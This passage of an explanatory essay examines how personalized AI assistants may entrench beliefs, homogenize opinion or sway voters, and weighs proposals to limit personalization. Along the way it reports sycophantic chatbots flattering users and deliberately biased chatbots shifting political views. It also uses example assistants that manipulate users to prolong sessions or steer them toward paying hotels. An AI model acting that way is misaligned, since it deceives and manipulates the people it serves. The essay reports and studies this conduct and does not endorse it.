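The criticism of the weights is right, but the simulation is still some evidence that chatbots give fairly moderate answers. The formula moves every user a fifth of the way toward whatever the chatbot said, so Burn-Murdoch assumed the size of the shift but not its direction. If the chatbots had echoed their users, nobody would have moved, and if they had exaggerated their users' views, opinions would have spread apart. Because the size was assumed, the result is no evidence of how far real people follow chatbots.

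The best evidence that chatbots can correct people comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in *Science* in 2024. In the study, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. The model tailored its rebuttals to each person's evidence, so a form of personalization reduced false belief, the reverse of what chapter 16 predicts.

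Later work shows that whether a model strengthens or weakens a belief depends on its instructions. In 2026 Costello and another group of colleagues reported experiments in which GPT-4o argued either for or against a conspiracy theory, and it was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies. Developers also differ in what they allow. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalization, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request.

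The two camps mostly disagree about what an assistant does by default when its user states a view. Costello, Pennycook and Rand told their model to disagree, but ordinary assistants aren't given that instruction. Williams is probably right about questions where experts largely agree and the training text reflects that agreement, such as whether vaccines cause autism. Sycophancy is a greater risk on questions about values or uncertain predictions, and choosing a candidate involves many of both.

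### Fragmentation and homogenization together

Gabriel and colleagues also predict homogenization, the narrowing of the range of information and ideas that people meet. If assistants pull everyone toward expert opinion, as Williams expects, that would cause some homogenization. Both homogenization and the forecast fragmentation could happen, on different questions. Few voters have a view on a county water board, so a handful of similar models would give them all much the same answers. On abortion or immigration, users often reveal which side they are on, so the answers could differ between sides.

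Both could happen on a single question. If assistants gave every left-leaning user one summary of a debate and every right-leaning user another, opinions within each group would become more alike while the two groups moved further apart.

Writing tools may also narrow the range of opinion, because if millions of people use a tool with the same slant, it pushes them all the same way. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that AI autocomplete suggestions can nudge people's views on social issues, even when they ignore the suggestions.

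Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, used a simulation to study when homogenization does harm. In the main version, 100 simulated researchers each made 20 yes-or-no decisions about method, and the value of one decision depended on others. Researchers could experiment, copy a more successful neighbor or ask an AI, which could advise on half the decisions. When the AI recommended the leading researcher's choices to everyone, the diversity of approaches fell by 25% on average. The advice helped when the AI's half of the decisions was largely separate from the other half and researchers used the AI moderately. When the halves were closely linked, the advice often didn't fit researchers' other decisions, and heavy use left the community worse off than having no AI.

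Personalized advice, which identified the one change that would most help a particular researcher, improved results across a wider range of problems and, at low rates of use, preserved or even slightly increased diversity. This suggests that personalization could counter homogenization, but the simulated AI tailored its advice to each researcher's situation to help them succeed, rather than to their opinions to win their approval, as a sycophantic assistant would. An election assistant that personalized its answers in the same way would explain how a tax plan affects someone with the voter's income, whether or not the voter likes the answer.

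The simulated researchers could also see when a neighbor's approach worked better, and they eventually converged on a shared solution. Voters rarely get such clear feedback. Diversity helps a community when its members compare their ideas, and epistemic fragmentation occurs when they stop comparing them.

In a more dramatic warning, Cawley (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity*, a TechRadar article of October 2, that a "vicious cycle" could cause a global knowledge collapse. The economist Andrew Peterson modeled such a collapse in 2024, with people choosing between costly sources that cover the full range of knowledge and cheaper AI content that leaves out rare ideas. When AI content was 20% cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount. This result depends on the assumption that AI drops unusual ideas, and a well-designed assistant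 could instead help people find them.

### Weaponized assistants and the 2026 midterms

Gabriel and colleagues predicted that malicious actors could use an assistant's repeated, personal conversations to nudge voters gradually toward a viewpoint. Chatbots have the basic ability to sway political views. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) reports that deliberately biased chatbots built by researchers did so within a few messages, often by changing how they framed a topic.

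The US midterm elections of November 2026 were an early test of whether anyone would do this at scale. Campaigns had spent at least $137 million on AI-generated ads by mid-October, according to *New York Times* reporting cited by Kotran. Kotran also quotes a field report from Harvard's Ash Center, which found no standout cases, as of late October, of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) significantly misleading a particular group of voters.

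That is good news about deepfakes, but we can learn little from it about weaponized assistants. An ad or a fake video is public, so journalists and opponents can find it. Gabriel and colleagues expected manipulation through assistants to be harder to detect because it happens in private conversations and the content keeps changing. The Ash Center's report also predates the final days of the campaign. A year before the vote, Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) warned that the most important uses of AI in the midterms might not become known until 2027 or later. It gave the precedent of the 2016 Trump campaign, which appeared to be neglecting data but was working with Cambridge Analytica, a firm that exploited voters' social media data.

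## The proposal to limit personalization, and who disagrees

To reduce these risks, Gabriel and colleagues suggest limiting how far assistants adapt to their users. They list this as one of many options in both chapter 9, to keep people from trusting an assistant too much, and chapter 16, to keep political information balanced.

### The remedies

Chapter 9 matches its remedies to the mechanisms of influence. Against unearned familiarity, it suggests restricting personalization, memory and how often people interact with an assistant. Developers could also limit phrases such as "I think" and "I feel", avoid human-like voices and faces, and remind users that they are not talking to a person. Other remedies address other mechanisms:

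- Perceived knowledge: flag answers that come from a web search, and let users highlight a claim to see sources on it.
- Vulnerability: check users' ages, offer a "safe mode" that avoids high-risk topics, and suggest breaks after long sessions.
- Hidden aims: train the assistant to announce when it is trying to influence the user, and how.
- Pressure: restrict flattery, bullying and gaslighting, which makes people doubt their own experience.

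Most of these measures would improve the fitness assistant. It would have to drop the "date ready" pop-up and admit that it was trying to prolong the session. The limit on memory has a drawback, though. An assistant that forgets its user's old knee injury may seem less like a friend, but it also gives worse advice.

Chapter 12 calls for action at three levels so that users trust assistants and their developers only as much as they deserve. In *design*, developers should study which features give users a false impression of an assistant's competence or motives. Some human-like features may be acceptable, such as a friendly manner that encourages a child to work with a math tutor. In *company practice*, developers should publish evidence for their claims, set up review bodies, and have teams independent of the product's builders test it. In *outside governance*, regulators, auditors and civil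 society groups should check those practices and give users a way to seek redress.

Gabriel and colleagues include the outside level because companies have competing commercial goals, and because they get immediate credit for making a public commitment but face few consequences for breaking it. For example, the travel assistant's developer designed it to favor hotels that pay. Better design research would not help, but an auditor could find the arrangement. Responsibility may still be hard to assign when one company builds the language model and another builds the assistant.

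"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" proposes in chapter 16 to limit personalization and add prompts that encourage critical thinking, so that users don't get a biased view of public issues. Assistants should also cite their sources systematically, and developers could prevent them from expressing political opinions. Companies and policymakers could use licenses and terms of service to restrict the use of assistants for campaigning, lobbying and persuading voters.

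The chapter acknowledges weaknesses in these ideas. An advanced model might pick the sources it expects people to find persuasive. Critics of social media platforms' bans on political ads said the bans helped incumbents, who already had ample resources. Prompts meant to improve users' thinking could undermine their autonomy unless the assistant is open about them.

### The conflict with the promised benefits

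The same report also describes substantial benefits from personalization. Its final chapter lists opportunities such as personalized coaching and recommendations based partly on preferences that an assistant learns over time. Chapter 4 describes an assistant helping a user who wants to run long distances faster. It suggests routes, takes that goal into account when the user asks about food, and perhaps offers encouragement at the right moment. To do this well, it would probably need "deep access" to the user's digital and physical life.

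This is very close to the fitness assistant, but this time it is described as a benefit. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that limiting memory may make an assistant less useful. They call for a careful assessment of the benefits and drawbacks but don't carry one out.

Part of the conflict goes away if the limit applies only to public issues, as chapter 16 presents it, and coaching only to private goals. But public issues and private goals overlap. Suppose a user mentions having diabetes while asking for recipes, and later asks about a ballot measure on drug prices. The assistant could use the diagnosis to explain what the measure would mean for that user, or to present only the side a patient would probably like.

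Limiting personalization by type of information may therefore work better than limiting it by topic. An assistant could use a person's circumstances but ignore their opinions when it selects facts and arguments. The simulation by Fazelpour and colleagues gives this idea some support, because advice fitted to each researcher's situation helped the group. The separation would be imperfect, since a person's job, religion and hometown are often clues to how they vote.

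The proposal also doesn't specify how much to limit personalization. Chapter 9 offers general considerations rather than a detailed content policy, and it sets no maximum for how long an assistant should remember something or how often people should use it. The final chapter makes developers responsible for limiting personalization, while its suggestions for policymakers concern political uses, impersonation and labels. Relying on developers is a weak point because, according to chapter 4, they are likely to have an incentive to gather as much of the user's context as they can.

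A less noticed idea in the chapter on well-being avoids some of these problems. An assistant could offer several plans with different trade-offs and let the user choose. A runner might get one schedule aimed at a faster time and another with less risk of injury. Both would draw on what the assistant knows about the runner, but the runner would see that there was a choice.

### Critics and advocates

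Some critics think personalization is only part of the problem. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues question the chat format itself in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026). Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues blame the single voice in which chatbots answer in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026). The two papers are not independent, because Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face worked on both and the later one builds on the earlier.

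Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School, who also led the 2024 research on personalized messages, warns instead that AI tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences" (CBS News, *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, 2026). Her study, *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025), concludes that using agents built on language models makes people's choices less distinctive and less diverse.

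The best-known advocates of personalization run companies that sell assistants. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter called "Personal Superintelligence" that describes a future assistant that "knows us deeply" and devices such as glasses that pick up what their wearer sees and hears. When OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to all of a user's past conversations in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, looked forward to systems that get to know people over their lives. That month, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, presented the company's Copilot as a companion that remembers details of its user's life.

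These people were mostly not responding to the 2024 proposal or to each other, but their positions can be compared:

| Who | Position on personalization | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel and colleagues | Limit it, especially on public issues | It can create unearned trust and reinforce bias |
| Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues | Rely less on chatbots in general | Memory and personalization invite people to treat software as a social partner |
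| Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues | Show several perspectives at once | One finished answer discourages thought and hides disagreement |
| Sandra Matz | Avoid keeping people within their known preferences | Choices become predictable and alike |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Deepen it | An assistant that knows people well can help them reach their own goals |
| Sam Altman | Extend it over a lifetime | It makes assistants far more useful |
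| Mustafa Suleyman | Keep it, but don't make AI seem like a person | Companions should serve people without appearing conscious |

### Would a different interface help?

If the chat format is to blame, a chatbot with no memory would still cause most of the harm, because it would give one fluent answer and rarely signal that the answer was open to dispute. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues point to an experiment in which models from different developers were asked for a metaphor for time, and all gave one of the same two answers. They recommend tools with sliders, visual controls and simulations, and mention Google's NotebookLM, which organizes its answers around documents the user uploads.

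An election tool of this kind might have sliders for how much a voter cares about rent, taxes and schools, and re-rank the candidates as the voter moves them. It would be highly personalized, but voters could see how their preferences affected the ranking and try other settings. This is an advantage over an assistant that infers their views and adjusts its answers without telling them.

Dropping the chat interface doesn't remove the risks of personalization, though. Social media feeds also adapt to their users, who can rarely see how. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues also grant that chat benefits some people, including language learners and people with certain disabilities. They object to its dominance and say that its long-term effects still need study.

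Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues would keep the conversation but have several personas answer each question. In their mock-up, a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher respond side by side, and the user has to weigh their answers. The Skeptic would raise objections to the housing plan from the earlier example even if the user had mentioned a hunch that it would work.

The evidence for this design is indirect. They cite a study of 94 university students in which those who used a chatbot that asked probing questions scored higher on research projects and on reflective thinking. But that chatbot had only one persona, so the study supports challenging users more than using several personas. Another study found that several AI agents shifted people's opinions more than one agent did. A panel whose members all lean the same way could therefore be worse than an ordinary chatbot.

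Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues note that users who choose their own panel of personas may invite only the disagreement they find comfortable. Their choice of critics would then reintroduce personalization, and they might feel that they had heard all sides. The authors acknowledge that researchers know very little about how people would use such interfaces over time.

### Would less personalization make people more alike?

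Matz argues that language models favor likely answers, so they give people conventional suggestions about which movie to watch or what color to paint a wall. Matz also argues that an assistant's suggestions stay within the user's known preferences. Less personalization would address only the second problem, and it could make different users' suggestions even more alike.

An assistant that knows someone mostly watches thrillers will probably suggest another thriller, while one that knows nothing about them may suggest the same popular film it suggests to everyone. Neither is likely to suggest an obscure documentary that the person would have loved. Gabriel and colleagues worry about both entrenched views and a narrower range of ideas, so limiting personalization could reduce the first problem but worsen the second. An assistant could instead use what it knows to suggest things outside the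 user's habits, but it would need to know more about the user to do this.

### Does knowing people better serve them?

The advocates are right that many kinds of help depend on knowing the person. A tutor who remembers which step a student keeps getting wrong is better than one who starts over every day. Zuckerberg also has a reasonable point about freedom, since people have different goals and a company shouldn't choose them on people's behalf.

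However, the argument depends on the assistant using what it knows for the user's benefit. Memory can make an assistant more competent, but it doesn't improve the developer's motives, which is why chapter 12 treats the two kinds of trust separately. Detailed knowledge of a user can help that user and also be valuable to advertisers. Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize ads.

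Altman suggested a sensible test in August 2025. He wrote that heavy reliance on ChatGPT would be fine if people were making progress toward their own goals, but bad if they felt better after using it while being nudged away from their longer-term well-being. Gabriel and colleagues draw much the same distinction between short-term wishes and long-term interests. The disagreement is mainly about whether companies should extend assistants' memory before anyone can reliably tell these outcomes apart.

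Suleyman is enthusiastic about AI companions, but he partly agrees with the critics. In his August 2025 essay "We must build AI for people; not to be a person", he argued against AI that appears conscious and listed memory among the features that could create this impression. He accepts limits on how human an assistant seems, which overlaps with chapter 9, but his company promotes the memory that the chapter would restrict.

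### What users like

Any remedy that makes assistants less agreeable has a commercial cost. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues describe a 2026 study in *Science* in which sycophantic chatbots validated users almost 50% more than people judging the same situations did. Users in the study trusted and preferred the sycophantic chatbots.

People may think harder with a demanding assistant and still choose to use an agreeable one. A company that relies on ratings would choose the agreeable version, and if only one company followed the report's advice, it might lose customers to its competitors.

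### What Google shipped

Google has made its assistant, Gemini, more personalized since the report came out. In August 2025 it introduced a setting that lets Gemini learn from past chats, and turned it on by default. Users could switch it off or open temporary chats that don't affect later answers. In January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on services such as Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. It was off by default at launch, and users chose which services to connect. They could also regenerate an answer without personalization.

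Google said that Gemini would try not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive subjects such as health, but would discuss them if the user asked. It also warned of "over-personalization", in which Gemini connects unrelated things. Gemini might conclude from many photos taken at a golf course that a user loves golf, when the user actually goes there to be with a child who plays.

These measures give users more control than the 2024 proposal but do less to protect their beliefs. Google warns that Gemini may misunderstand the user, while Gabriel and colleagues worried as much about an assistant that understands the user correctly and supplies the views they want to hear. Controls of this kind work best against errors that annoy people, such as the one in the golf example, which the parent will soon notice. A voter who receives accurate but one-sided facts probably won't notice a problem,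 and so has no reason to open the settings.

Google has also restricted what Gemini can do, a separate remedy in chapter 16. It announced limits on election-related questions in December 2023, four months before the report came out. These limits prevent bad political advice but also withhold good answers, including simple ones about how to vote.

### The 2026 follow-up

Four of the report's authors, including Gabriel, returned to the subject in March 2026. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems that pursue knowledge without sustained human input and shape what people know, for example as researchers, journalists or tutors. They still warn that a highly personalized agent could trap its user in an "epistemic silo" by leaving out unfamiliar views. But they expect personalization to help people learn too, and most of their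 remedies concern how an agent reasons and the institutions around it.

They ask for three qualities in an agent:

- *Competence* includes telling established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and keeping knowledge up to date. An agent that learns of a new pope should also reconsider what it says about the Catholic Church's views.
- *Falsifiability* means that people can check a claim and show it to be wrong. The agent should explain what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would change its conclusion.
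- *Epistemic virtues* are habits such as truthfulness, humility about what it knows and willingness to revise a belief.

Falsifiable answers could let users see personalization without removing it. For example, an election assistant might say that it ranked one candidate first because the user cares most about rent, and that another would come first if the user cared more about taxes. The user could then question the ranking. Such an explanation is more informative than a list of sources, chapter 16's main check on factual claims, because it also shows how the assistant used the user's preferences.

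However, today's models often give plausible explanations that don't reflect how they reached an answer. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a detailed explanation can make users trust a system too much or may go unread. They also recognize that users may find an assistant that offers opposing views unhelpful or pedantic, the same commercial problem the earlier proposals faced.

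Outside the agent, they propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have selected and checked. Libraries, universities and heritage organizations would maintain them as references for what is true. If AI-generated errors spread across the web, an assistant could still check a date or a scientific finding against a sanctuary.

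Sanctuaries would help more with false information than with one-sided information. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, accurate examples misled people because of how the chatbot chose them, and an assistant could choose just as selectively from a sanctuary. The curators would also have to decide what to include, which is harder for the causes of a civil war than for the boiling point of water.

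The follow-up is clearer than the 2024 report about who should decide. Marchal and colleagues want the public, experts and community representatives to help set standards for trustworthy agents, and they suggest that legitimacy might depend on broad participation instead of directives from developers. Every agent would respect a few fixed limits, such as refusing to incite violence. Beyond those limits, an agent could add context that matters to society by default and leave control to the user. Someone curious about the flat-Earth theory could still explore it, but would also learn why scientists reject it.
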